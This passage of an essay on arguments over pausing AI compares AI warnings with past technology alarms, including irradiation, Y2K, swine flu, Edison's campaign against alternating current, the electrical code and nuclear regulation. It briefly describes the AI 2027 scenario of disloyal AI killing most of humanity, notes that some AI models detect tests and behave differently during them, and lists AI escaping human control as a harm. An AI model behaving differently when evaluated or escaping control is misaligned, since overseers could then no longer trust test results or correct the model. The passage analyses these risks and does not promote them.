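Food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams, is a better example of harmful caution. American regulators gave no new approvals from the late 1960s until the early 1980s, and later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits would exceed the costs by more than two to one. Even in this case, Hansen and Tickner point out that cleaner slaughterhouses and kitchens could have prevented many of the same illnesses.

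In October 2026 Tom Palmer of the Atlas Network, which supports free-market think tanks, made the case for modern technology at a festival in Łódź, Poland. He said that technology has historically improved life in free societies, but that people must keep it away from authoritarians (Dalmia and Palmer, *Technology Will Help Humanity*, 2026). Meeting that condition requires someone to decide who gets the technology and stop everyone else from getting it, which is much of what the critics are asking for.

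People who agree on the benefits of AI, and even on the size of the risk, can still disagree about a delay because they expect different things to happen during it. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a two-year delay postpones medicines that would save a million lives a year, so two million people die who would have lived. With eight billion people alive, the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.025 percentage points (2 million ÷ 8 billion). Researchers who spent the two years finding and fixing faults might well achieve such a tiny reduction. But if nobody used the time, or if less careful developers caught up, the two million would die without any reduction in the risk.

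### A rival will build it anyway

According to this argument, stopping is useless because someone else will carry on. The danger would remain, and the side that stopped would lose its advantage.

Fear of a German atomic bomb persuaded many physicists to work on the American one. The German army had given up hope of a wartime bomb in 1942, but the Allies did not learn this until 1944. Rotblat left Los Alamos when he heard. Almost everyone else stayed, and by then the project no longer depended on the fear of a German bomb.

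Germ weapons are a case where one country held back and its rival carried on. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them but secretly expanded its own programme. The United States still gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military value in germ weapons. The argument that holding back is a mistake because rivals will carry on therefore needs a second premise, that being first is worth a great deal.

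Vice President JD Vance made the AI version of this argument in May 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the American government might ever pause AI development. Vance said he did not know, and asked what would happen if the United States paused and China did not.

Talk of a race was common well before that. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched American news from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI. In 2020, the "competition" frame appeared 728 times, about as often as the other three frames they counted (killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush) combined. However, they counted by computer, looking for words such as "battle" or "rivalry" close to "AI", which also picks up ordinary business competition. The outlet with the most hits was PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases. More than 95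 percent of the articles used none of the four frames.

Whether a rival would carry on depends partly on what it wants. If two countries each most want to be the only one with the technology, each gains by building it whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stop is worthless in it unless someone can enforce the promise. But if both would prefer that nobody had the technology, each builds it only for fear that the other will, and inspectors who could show that both had stopped would remove the reason to continue. The size of the lead matters too, because a country can pause for six months and still be ahead only if its lead is longer than that.

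The AI companies say they are in something like the second situation. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, and conclude that the companies trust neither themselves nor each other in an unregulated race. If so, each company's claim that a rival would build the technology anyway is a reason for rules that bind all of them, though it is still an objection to rules that bind companies in only one country.

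### The warnings serve those who give them

Edison's warnings about alternating current served his own business, so there is some precedent for suspecting the motives of people who warn about a technology. In 1976 President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American against a new swine flu. According to Hansen and Tickner, two congressmen, Henry Waxman and Andrew Maguire, implied that the programme might be a rip-off that would bring vaccine makers huge profits.

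Half a century later critics accuse AI companies of profiting from fear of their own product. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions of the charge:

- *Hype*: software that could kill everyone must be clever enough to do your accounts. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, suspects something similar, writing that somebody from the industry predicts doom whenever AI drops out of the news, because attention brings investment.
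- *Distraction*: newspapers that are writing about extinction have less room for plagiarism and water use.
- *Capture*: if AI is too dangerous for most people to build, governments may let only a few large companies build it. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) responded to the companies' joint request by suggesting that they might want to "block new competitors".

AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarms, but with motives unclear* (2026) added politics, since the warnings came shortly before the US midterm elections.

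Alexander considers all three versions "clearly false" for three reasons. First, people outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more. Second, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Third, frightening the public about your own product would be a very stupid way to make money.

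The first two replies are good evidence that executives did not invent the fear to sell software. Academics may also want to believe their field is very important, but they had no AI company's shares to promote. The third reply is weaker, because companies sometimes benefit from rules that burden them if the rules burden smaller competitors more.

Stoller (2026) complains in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that the people building AI are deciding how governments will control it, and none of the three addresses this complaint. That can happen even if they are entirely sincere. The economist Bruce Yandle made this point in 1983 with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on principle, bootleggers supported them because the laws increased their Sunday sales, and legislators could please both.

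A better way to look for regulatory capture is to read the proposed rule. A law that required $10 million of safety tests for every AI model would keep out start-ups, because only giant companies could pay for the tests. If the law covered only models that cost a billion dollars to train, the burden would fall on the giant companies instead. A company lobbying for this second version is probably not trying to keep small competitors out.

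Self-interest can distort reassurances as well as warnings. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some industries recruited reputable scientists to deny or cast doubt on risks. In a 2017 study of three decades of American newspaper coverage, ITIF, a technology think tank, found that claims about a technology's benefits came mostly from business and claims about its problems mostly from campaigners and government. AI companies, by contrast, make both kinds of claim. Their motives are a reason to give their testimony less weight, but not to discount a test result that outsiders can repeat. The swine flu warning turned out to be wrong because the virus failed to spread, not because vaccine makers profited.

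### People have always panicked about new technology

In 1998 Lieberman and Kwon of the American Council on Science and Health published a collection of what they called the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times. Similar lists now appear in arguments about AI. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* describes the fear of AI as another in a series of mistaken panics, including predictions of famine in 1964 and of overpopulation in the early 1970s. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) argues more hopefully that history shows technology making lives better.

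*Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), a column by Marie Boran on the Irish site TechCentral.ie, is a lively recent version of this argument. Boran recalls "bicycle face", an affliction that Victorians expected women cyclists to develop, and "grey goo", a swarm of tiny self-copying machines that would consume all living things. Boran ends by predicting that in thirty years somebody will be writing about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s. But the column concedes that the loudest alarms now come from AI's makers, and calls this "a genuinely new development worth watching".

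A post at the Genetic Literacy Project describes a "Tech Panic Cycle", in which people try the new tool, discover that the alarmists exaggerated and lose interest. The psychologist Amy Orben has described a related cycle in worries about the media that children use.

Some of the examples on these lists are doubtful. Boran includes newspaper warnings from the 1940s that the computer, a "controlled monster", might become "the monster in control". Whether machines will take control is still disputed, so counting that warning as a false alarm assumes the answer. The predicted famine on CSIS's list did not come, partly because people believed the prediction. Plant breeders who feared famine developed new varieties of wheat and rice, and harvests rose enormously.

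A hand-picked list of past panics cannot show how often alarms prove right, even if every example on it is sound. If 30 of 100 alarms proved right, an author who wants to show that people panic too easily could pick ten of the 70 that proved wrong. The author could print the same ten if only one of the 100 had proved right. Statisticians call this selection bias, and drawing the ten at random would remove it. All ten would then be false about 2 percent of the time if 30 of the 100 alarms were right, and 90 percent of the time if only one was.

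Lists of ignored warnings have the same fault. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of cases in which nobody acted on early warnings. The editors invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Someone who read only that volume might conclude that warnings are always right.

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) examines a different record, that of past predictions about AI, and reaches the opposite conclusion from Boran. The critic Ed Zitron said in 2024 that generative AI had peaked. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks, and that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots.

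Kokotajlo is also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, a laboratory keeps developing AI after its systems turn disloyal, because China is two months behind, and in 2030 AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons. Bregman reports that events are running five months ahead of this scenario, a figure from the blog of Kokotajlo's own organisation. Independent evidence supports part of this. The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping.

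Bregman has chosen examples too, a sceptic with a very bad record and a forecaster with a very good one. If 100 people each made ten yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin, about one of them would get nine or more right and could afterwards be presented as a prophet. Luck is a poor explanation for the accuracy of Kokotajlo's essay, because the predictions were detailed and most people in 2021 would have rejected them. But forecasts that share a premise tend to succeed or fail together. Most of Zitron's depended on AI hitting a limit, and most of Kokotajlo's on AI continuing to improve, so each record mainly tests one premise rather than dozens of separate claims.

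The prediction about AI's capability has held up. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called the scenario's opening claim about AI's impact "pure speculation", but progress since then has made such objections look much weaker. This does not mean that capable systems will attack people. Kokotajlo's forecasting record is a good reason to take the prediction of very powerful AI seriously, but a weaker reason to expect AI to massacre humans.

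### A check of 88 alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency addressed the lack of false alarms in its first volume with a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in the second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The analysis had first appeared in a journal as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which somebody claimed that a government had regulated a danger that did not exist. Most of the 88 cases came from four books, including Lieberman and Kwon's.

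They accepted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and scientists could later say with high confidence, meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk was not there. Only four cases passed. Here is how all 88 came out:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
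| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three genuine false alarms were swine flu, food irradiation and the Southern corn leaf blight. In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra corn because it expected the blight to ruin the harvest again. Even that alarm was partly right. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

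People misuse the "four out of 88" figure when they quote it against the argument that people have always panicked about new technologies. The study asked about needless regulation, and most panics never lead to any regulation. The 11 alarms that led to no regulation include the fear that the measles vaccine causes autism, a mistaken panic that led frightened parents to leave their children unvaccinated. They also include the alarm over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women.

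Critics had put forward all 88 cases as false alarms, but Hansen and Tickner judged 28 of them to be real risks. Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that they called risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, Cox says they treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as measurements and statistical associations as proven causes. Criteria like these could classify a non-existent risk as real.

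The number of undecided cases also depends on a demanding standard for showing safety. At the time, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans, so very few products could have met that standard. Mobile phones were among the 32 undecided cases, and a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between them and brain cancer. A looser standard would count more cases as false alarms.

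Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" goes further than their sample supports. The sample contains only cases that critics chose to complain about, so it cannot show how often regulators in general act needlessly. The study does show that lists of false alarms include many alarms that were true or undecided, so any such list is unreliable until it is checked.

### When the feared disaster does not come

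Programmers once saved memory by storing years as two digits, which meant that many computers would read 2000 as 1900. The consultancy Gartner estimated beforehand that repairing this fault, known as Y2K, would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but that alone does not show whether the fear was exaggerated or the repairs had worked.

There is good evidence that the Y2K fault was real. In the 1990s, cash registers at a Michigan grocer crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. When Chrysler tested a car plant by setting its clocks forward, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out, according to the company's chairman, Robert Eaton. Some faults went unrepaired. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of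 Down's syndrome.

The evidence that the Y2K danger was exaggerated comes mainly from countries and businesses that did little to prepare. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet had few serious failures. Many small businesses waited to see what would break. In 2005 the economist John Quiggin argued that waiting would have cost less for most non-critical systems.

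Comparing countries that prepared heavily for Y2K with those that did little is imperfect, because the latter used many of the same programs as everyone else, and American companies had already corrected some of them. Russia also relied less on computers. Still, if the predictions of blackouts and empty shops had been right, at least one of the many neglected systems should have caused a disaster. Most likely, the fault was real and the repairs to computers at banks, power companies and hospitals were worth making, but the predictions of general collapse were wrong and some of the money was wasted.

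Swine flu is much easier to judge. Only about 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease. The virus did not appear anywhere that winter, even in countries that had vaccinated nobody, so the vaccine cannot explain its absence. Scientists measured the damage to the ozone layer, which critics also listed as a false alarm, and saw the ozone begin to recover after governments banned the chemicals responsible.

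AI developers will often be in the position of the Y2K programmers. If a company tests a model, finds that it helps people make pathogens, and fixes the problem before release, the public will see only that no epidemic happened, unless the company publishes what the model did before the fix, as Chrysler did with its Y2K clock test.

### What a fair base rate would need

The base rate here is the share of past alarms about new technologies that proved right. To estimate it fairly, researchers would have to choose the alarms before looking at how they turned out. They could take every warning about a new technology from the front pages of several newspapers in randomly chosen years, much as Nisbet and Huge collected their articles on biotechnology. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur takes a step toward this by judging fears about the health risks of technology from a fixed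 period, 1948 to 1971.

They would also need to write down what each warning predicted, and by when. "Computers will cause failures in January 2000" and "civilisation will collapse in January 2000" have different outcomes, so an author could choose the wording that produces the total they want. Coders who don't know the study's purpose should then sort the outcomes, with separate categories for dangers that people prevented and cases that are still undecided. The result would be a range. In Hansen and Tickner's sample, for example, the share of real risks is 32 percent if all 32 undecided cases turn out harmless, and 68 percent if they all turn out harmful.

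Choosing which alarms to include is harder, because most of the 88 concern chemicals, food and medicines. Counting only warnings about machines will give a different rate from counting every health scare, and neither group is obviously the better comparison for AI. Warnings of extinction have to be left out of the count, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true.

Even a good base rate is only a starting point. Suppose that 30 percent of comparable alarms prove right, and that a safety test gives a result that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds rise from 30:70 to 60:70, a probability of about 46 percent. A second result of the same strength would raise it to 63 percent, so after a few informative tests the base rate matters less than the test results.

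A warning can also be worth acting on when the danger is unlikely. By Hansen and Tickner's figures, the 1968 flu pandemic cost the American economy $3.9 billion, while Ford's vaccination programme had a budget of $135 million. Counting only money, and ignoring inflation, the programme was worth its budget if the vaccine would have prevented all of the loss from a similar pandemic and the chance of one was above 3.5 percent. If the vaccine would have prevented half the loss, the chance had to be above 7 percent. The pandemic never came, but Ford's advisers had reasons to put the chance higher than that, including the belief that every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic.

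## Electricity: from deaths in the street to safety codes

New Yorkers admired electric light well before they feared it. Jonnes recounts in *New York City's First Blackout* (2004) that arc lamps, which produce a bright white light between two carbon rods, spread through the city's shops, theatres and main avenues in the 1880s, and that people were proud of the lights. Many of these lamps ran on circuits of 2,000 volts or more. The lighting companies hung their wires among telegraph, telephone and burglar-alarm lines and let the insulation decay.

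### Five years of warnings and a death at lunchtime

In 1884 New York's legislature told companies in the state's largest cities to bury their wires by November 1885. Everyone soon accepted that the deadline was impossible. Later laws created a commission to get underground conduits built, and then a Board of Electrical Control to decide who could string or repair a wire. The companies resisted. The Brush company threatened to leave New York City, according to a local history from the City University of New York. Western Union, the telegraph company, argued that Congress had given it the right to run lines along post roads. It lost on nearly every point in April 1889, when a federal court upheld the burial laws in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Mayor of the City of New York*.

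Electric wires were already killing people in New York. In April 1888 a 15-year-old pedlar named Streiffer took hold of a dangling wire on East Broadway and died instantly. *Invisible but Essential*, Mandelstam's teaching guide from the city's archives, reprints the *New-York Daily Tribune*'s bitter remark that it was "almost a pity that it wasn't a millionaire", since a rich man's death might have got the wires buried.

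On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, was working on telegraph wires above a lunchtime crowd at Chambers and Centre Streets. Such wires normally carried only a weak current, but one had touched a power line elsewhere. The shock killed Feeks in front of thousands of people, and his body hung there for more than an hour. The *New York Times* described blue flames coming from his mouth and nostrils. The *Herald*'s headline was "Roasted On a Wire Gridiron".

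Political scientists would call this a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that draws public attention to a problem. But the city had already started to act. On 9 October, the day after another lineman died, the Board had resolved that companies must stop using overhead lighting wires until its expert certified them safe. The day after Feeks died, Mayor Hugh Grant ordered the commissioner of public works to take down every badly insulated wire. On 14 October two companies shut off more than a thousand lamps, and the companies soon persuaded a judge to block the removals.

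An appeal court reversed that decision before the end of the year. The companies argued that the Board had refused them permits for repairs, and that the city owed them a warning and time to fix each fault. In *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*, presiding judge Van Brunt answered that they could have gone to court for the permits and that inspecting the wires was their own job. A wire that might kill a passer-by was a public nuisance, which any citizen could remove. However, the commissioner could remove only dangerous wires, and a company that lost a sound one could sue. The legality of each removal therefore depended on the state of the insulation, which an expert could check, rather than on how frightened people were.

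New York cut down miles of electric wire in the winter of 1889–90. In February 1890 a New Zealand newspaper article, *Electric Lighting* (archived in Papers Past), reported that the city's public electric lighting had "utterly collapsed". That was an exaggeration, but streets did go dark, the Brush company dismissed about 500 men, and explosions tore up the pavement over the new conduits, probably because sparks had ignited gas from leaking mains. The gas companies were "elated". According to CUNY's history, all the poles came down within a few years, but Mandelstam describes power lines on poles and roofs for decades afterwards, so the quick clearance probably happened only in the busiest districts.

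### The contest between direct and alternating current

Feeks died in the middle of a commercial fight. Edison's companies sold direct current, which flows one way, at no more than about 220 volts. George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, and sent it out at 1,000 volts or more. Two formulas explain why the higher voltage was worth so much money:

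power delivered = voltage × current

power lost as heat in the wire = current² × resistance

A company that raises the voltage tenfold can deliver the same power with a tenth of the current, and the same wire then wastes a hundredth as much power. Westinghouse could therefore use thin copper wire and put power stations on cheap land far from the customers. A transformer lowered the voltage before the current entered a house. Transformers do not work on steady direct current, so Edison's direct-current system needed thick copper wire and a station near the customers.

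In June 1888 Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, attacked alternating current in a letter to the *New York Evening Post*. Brown wrote that December that he had then asked Edison, whom he had never met, to lend him some instruments, and that Edison had immediately offered his private laboratory. In July 1888, at Columbia College, Brown forced a 76-pound Newfoundland mix into a wooden cage, as Kean (2021) describes in *The Cruel Animal Testing Behind Thomas Edison's Quest*. The dog survived direct-current shocks of up to 1,000 volts, and Brown then killed it with alternating current at about 330 volts. The comparison was nearly worthless because the direct current had already injured the dog.

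New York State had just decided to replace hanging with electrocution, but the law did not specify a type of current. In December 1888, after more animal tests, Brown wrote to Edison's assistant Arthur Kennelly that the state would undoubtedly choose alternating current, which would make the fight against using it for house lighting "a much easier one". Westinghouse refused to sell dynamos for executions, according to Scientific American's *The Westinghouse-Edison Rivalry*. Brown obtained some anyway, and in May 1889 he thanked Edison for a note that had helped.

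In August 1889 the *New York Sun* published 45 letters showing Brown's dealings with the Edison company and with another of Westinghouse's competitors. *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958) treats them as genuine, partly because Brown offered a reward for the conviction of whoever had stolen papers from his desk. A year later the state executed William Kemmler, a murderer, with a Westinghouse machine. The first shock was supposed to kill him instantly, but it left him breathing and the executioners had to give a second.

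Edison made his own case to the public in November 1889 with *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, published in the *North American Review*. The editor had telegraphed three days after Feeks's death and wanted the article immediately because, according to Edison's letter confirming the telegrams, the public would "probably have forgotten too much" by the following issue. Edison opposed burying high-voltage wires, arguing that all insulation eventually fails and that burial would only move the deaths to manholes, shops and houses. He wrote that nobody would make a nitroglycerine factory safe by putting it underground. He wanted the city to cap voltages and send inspectors, as it already did with steam boilers. He would have allowed direct current up to 600 or 700 volts and banned alternating current.

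### How much of the warning was true

Edison was right that high-voltage wires killed people and that insulation decayed. Physiologists later found that alternating current at the frequencies used for lighting can stop a heart more easily than the same amount of direct current. It also makes muscles clench, so that a hand cannot let go, as Edison described. But Edison was wrong to call direct current below 200 volts harmless, because it can kill. He also contradicted himself when he wrote that companies had no scientific or commercial excuse for high voltages, then explained that high voltages saved them a great deal of copper and land. By 1917, Hughes notes, alternating current made up more than 95 percent of the electrical energy generated in the United States.

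Brown's statistics deserve less trust. In October 1889 Brown sent Edison a list of deaths and blamed alternating current for an increase from 10 deaths in 1886 to 42 in 1888. The number of lamps and wires was also growing fast, so these totals cannot show that one current was more dangerous than the other. He itemised 18 deaths but clearly attributed only 10 of them to alternating current. Several victims had touched high-voltage circuits of other kinds. Westinghouse's agents, who had the opposite motive, investigated 30 deaths that Brown blamed on alternating current and accepted that it might have caused one of them.

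Much of what Edison proposed would have made any electrical system safer, but his commercial motive shows most clearly in the proposed ban on alternating current, which would mainly have removed a competitor. Edison disclosed that his company owned patents for an alternating system and that he had opposed using them, which suggests that he believed the warning he profited from. The hazard was real regardless of who described it, and in 1895 alternating current killed Franklin Pope, an engineer who had championed it.

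### How the fear became rules

Feeks's death helped put wires underground, but the national code grew mostly out of the fear that electricity would burn buildings down. Fire insurers had the strongest reason to worry because they paid for the damage. In May 1881 Edison assured New York's insurers that his lighting was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of that year, according to O'Reilly's *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*. The New York insurers wrote five rules, one of which required wires that could carry 50 percent more current than the equipment would draw.

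Insurers and electrical companies first tried to agree on national rules in August 1890, in Cape May, New Jersey. They founded a joint bureau, and a committee finished a code. But the bureau's president never called another meeting, and the insurers kept revising the rules without the electrical companies.

Insurers considered refusing to cover the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, where builders had run untried wiring close to walls of plaster and jute. They brought in William Merrill, a young inspector from Boston whose employers had rejected his idea of testing electrical equipment before it went on sale. His inspections helped persuade the insurers to cover the fair, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history. On 24 March 1894, Merrill ran the first test at his own laboratory, in a room above a fire patrol station. The laboratory, which became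 Underwriters Laboratories, had $350 of equipment and support from two regional insurers' organisations, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*.

By the end of 1895 the country had five recognised electrical standards, according to Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *Growth, challenges, and milestones*. This was expensive for the industry too. At the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules in March 1896, the president of the lighting companies' association complained that rule changes often made the companies throw out large stocks of material. Insurers, architects, fire engineers and telegraph companies had met there to try again to agree on common rules. Westinghouse and General Electric, which had absorbed Edison's company, each sent a delegate. Kennelly, who had helped with Brown's animal tests, came as an independent expert on how much current a wire could safely carry.

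The organisers sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe, according to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*. In 1897 the delegates unanimously recommended the resulting rules to their associations. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* contains many rules that an inspector can check with a meter or a ruler. For example, a rubber-covered copper wire of size 14 may carry up to 12 amperes. Power stations without continuous leak detectors should test their circuits at least once a day and keep the results. Telegraph wires must not share a cross-arm with power lines, a rule meant to prevent the kind of accident that killed Feeks.

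The code also sorted indoor wiring by voltage (up to 300, from 300 to 3,000, and above). Edison's boiler-style inspections and concern with voltage had survived, but the code did not include the ban on alternating current that would have helped his company.

The code was only a recommendation until somebody enforced it. Insurers could refuse to cover a badly wired building, and cities could copy the rules into their ordinances, as Pittsburgh's delegate intended to do. Boston's wire inspector told the conference that established contractors gave little trouble, and that the difficulty was with cheap operators who did not know how to do the work and hid it from inspectors.

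### Why insurers and engineers could settle it

Electrical accidents were suited to a technical solution for three reasons. They left visible harm, such as a body or a burnt building. Investigators could usually trace the cause, because the damage followed within seconds or hours and a bare wire often remained as evidence. Engineers could also test a remedy before relying on it, because wire of a given thickness that overheated at 20 amperes in Merrill's laboratory would do the same in a Boston theatre.

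These properties did not lead to quick action. Streiffer's death was visible and easy to explain, yet the wires stayed up for another year and a half. Action also required a group with money at stake and the power to say no. Fire insurers had both, but they lost no money when linemen died, which may be why their code says much more about preventing fires than about protecting linemen.

The properties narrowed the argument. Edison's and Westinghouse's successors could agree on how far apart two wires should be without the two men first agreeing about motives or which company deserved to win. The delegates did not try to settle who should own the power stations or what electricity should cost, which no test could have decided.

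### Which harms from AI resemble faulty wiring

Some harms from AI have all three properties, and others have almost none:

| Harm | Visible? | Cause traceable? | Remedy testable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer-service chatbot invents a refund policy | Yes | Yes, from the chat log | Yes |
| Hiring software unfairly rejects older applicants | Not to one applicant | Yes, with records of many applicants | Yes, with matched applications |
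| A chatbot makes a user's mental illness worse | Sometimes | Often disputed | Partly |
| Workers lose their jobs | Yes | Disputed, since employers cut jobs for many reasons | Hardly |
| Someone uses AI to make a pathogen | Only after an outbreak | With difficulty | Only in part |
| AI systems escape human control | Perhaps too late | Only if the records are intact | Only in part |

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. An insurer can price such a mistake, and an engineer can test a repair by asking the chatbot the same question a thousand times before and after. Technical standards could probably do for these everyday failures much of what the electrical code did for wiring.

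Standards bodies and insurers have started this work. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. A certificate shows that the organisation has suitable procedures, but not that a particular model is safe, whereas Merrill tested the switch itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, comes closer to his arrangement by combining a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. Other insurers have pulled back, as the Chicago insurers nearly did. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI.

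Insurers have good reason to be cautious about AI, because its failures may happen all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 buildings, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50,000 electrical fire in a year. It should expect about ten fires and $500,000 of claims a year, and the total will rarely be more than double that. Now suppose 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a hidden fault costs every one of them $50,000. The average yearly loss is still $500,000, but in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer owes $500 million. Fires could also cause many losses at once by spreading through a city, as Chicago's insurers knew from 1871, but a wiring fault in one building did not appear in all the others at the same time.

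The main obstacle with the worst harms is testing for them. Developers can measure whether a model gives useful advice on growing a virus, but they cannot ethically test whether a malicious user would succeed in starting an epidemic. They can rehearse an emergency shutdown, or plant a fault and see whether a monitoring system catches it. But some AI models can detect a test and behave differently during it, whereas a wire carries the same current whether or not anyone is inspecting it. A good test result may therefore be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

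The electrical code also improved through failure. Insurers kept paying for fires, investigators learned what had caused them, and committees changed the rules. That method works for a chatbot that gives customers the wrong refund policy, but it would be useless for a permanent loss of human control, since nobody could revise the standard afterwards.

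## Nuclear power: how accidents and new decision-makers changed the rules

The insurers who had helped make electric wiring safe would not carry the full risk of a nuclear reactor. A single accident might cost more than all of them could pay, and nobody had a record of past accidents to base a price on. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped damages from any one accident at $560 million and made the government responsible for most of that sum. Delmas and Heiman (2001), in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*, describe this as "effectively transferring liability to the government via taxpayers' wallets". Reactor safety therefore depended on government officials, and much of the argument over nuclear power was about which officials should decide.

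### How a policy monopoly forms and breaks

For about twenty years, two bodies made nearly all the decisions about US nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote reactors and protect the public from them, which Del Pero (2015), in *'We Are All Harrisburg'*, calls a significant conflict of interest. Congress supervised the Commission through a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house. Many represented states with nuclear laboratories or factories, and most were enthusiastic about nuclear power.

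The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call such an arrangement a policy monopoly, because a small group of officials, experts and firms who share one favourable view of a policy also control it. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, used nuclear power to explain how monopolies of this kind rise and fall, and they extended the theory to other policies in a 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. It has four steps:

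1. *A favourable image supports the monopoly.* If people think of reactors as clean, modern and best left to experts, politicians outside the group have little reason to interfere.
2. *Critics change the image.* They draw attention to something the experts have neglected, such as heated rivers or the cost of an accident.
3. *Other venues claim authority.* A venue is a body that decides policy, such as a court, an agency or a town council. Heated rivers concern people who protect fish, and expensive electricity concerns the state commissions that set prices.
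4. *The monopoly breaks.* Each new venue gives critics another place to speak. Their testimony makes the image worse, which attracts more venues.

Because the last two steps reinforce each other, a policy can stay the same for decades and then change within a few years. Under the theory, this can also happen without most of the public changing its mind. One judge may be enough if the new image brings the issue under a law that the judge enforces.

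Baumgartner and Jones measured nuclear power's public image by looking up articles about it in an index of American magazines and judging whether an industry executive would have been pleased to see each title. They also counted congressional hearings and noted which committees held them. Favourable titles far outnumbered unfavourable ones in the 1950s, but the balance had reversed by about 1970 and stayed that way for the rest of the period they studied. Hearings became more frequent and more critical during the 1970s, and spread from the Joint Committee to many others.

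Titles are a crude measure because they don't show which arguments critics were making, but they do show that coverage turned against nuclear power almost a decade before the accident at Three Mile Island. In West Germany, the communication researcher Hans Mathias Kepplinger found a similar change in seven newspapers and magazines, whose assessments of nuclear power became more negative from the end of the 1960s. He concluded that the later accidents received so much attention partly because journalists already distrusted the technology.

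### The Commission loses control

Nuclear power once had a favourable image well beyond the industry. Even Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the American student left, hoped in its 1962 manifesto that nuclear energy would help to break up "monster cities" into smaller communities. Utilities had ordered only 22 reactors between 1955 and 1965, but according to Del Pero they committed to 68 more in the next three years. A regulatory history on the website of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses American reactors, calls this the "bandwagon market".

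Early opponents mostly wanted to protect particular places. Residents stopped a plant proposed for the harbour of Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, and another that Consolidated Edison wanted to build in New York City. As utilities ordered more reactors, more communities had something to protect. Reactors also warm the rivers and bays that cool them, and the Atomic Energy Commission maintained that it could regulate radiation but not heat.

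The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission complied narrowly. Its licensing boards did not have to consider environmental effects unless someone raised them, and in cases already past a certain stage, they could ignore all effects except radiation. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the rules made "a mockery of the Act" and that the Commission had to weigh all environmental effects itself in every case.

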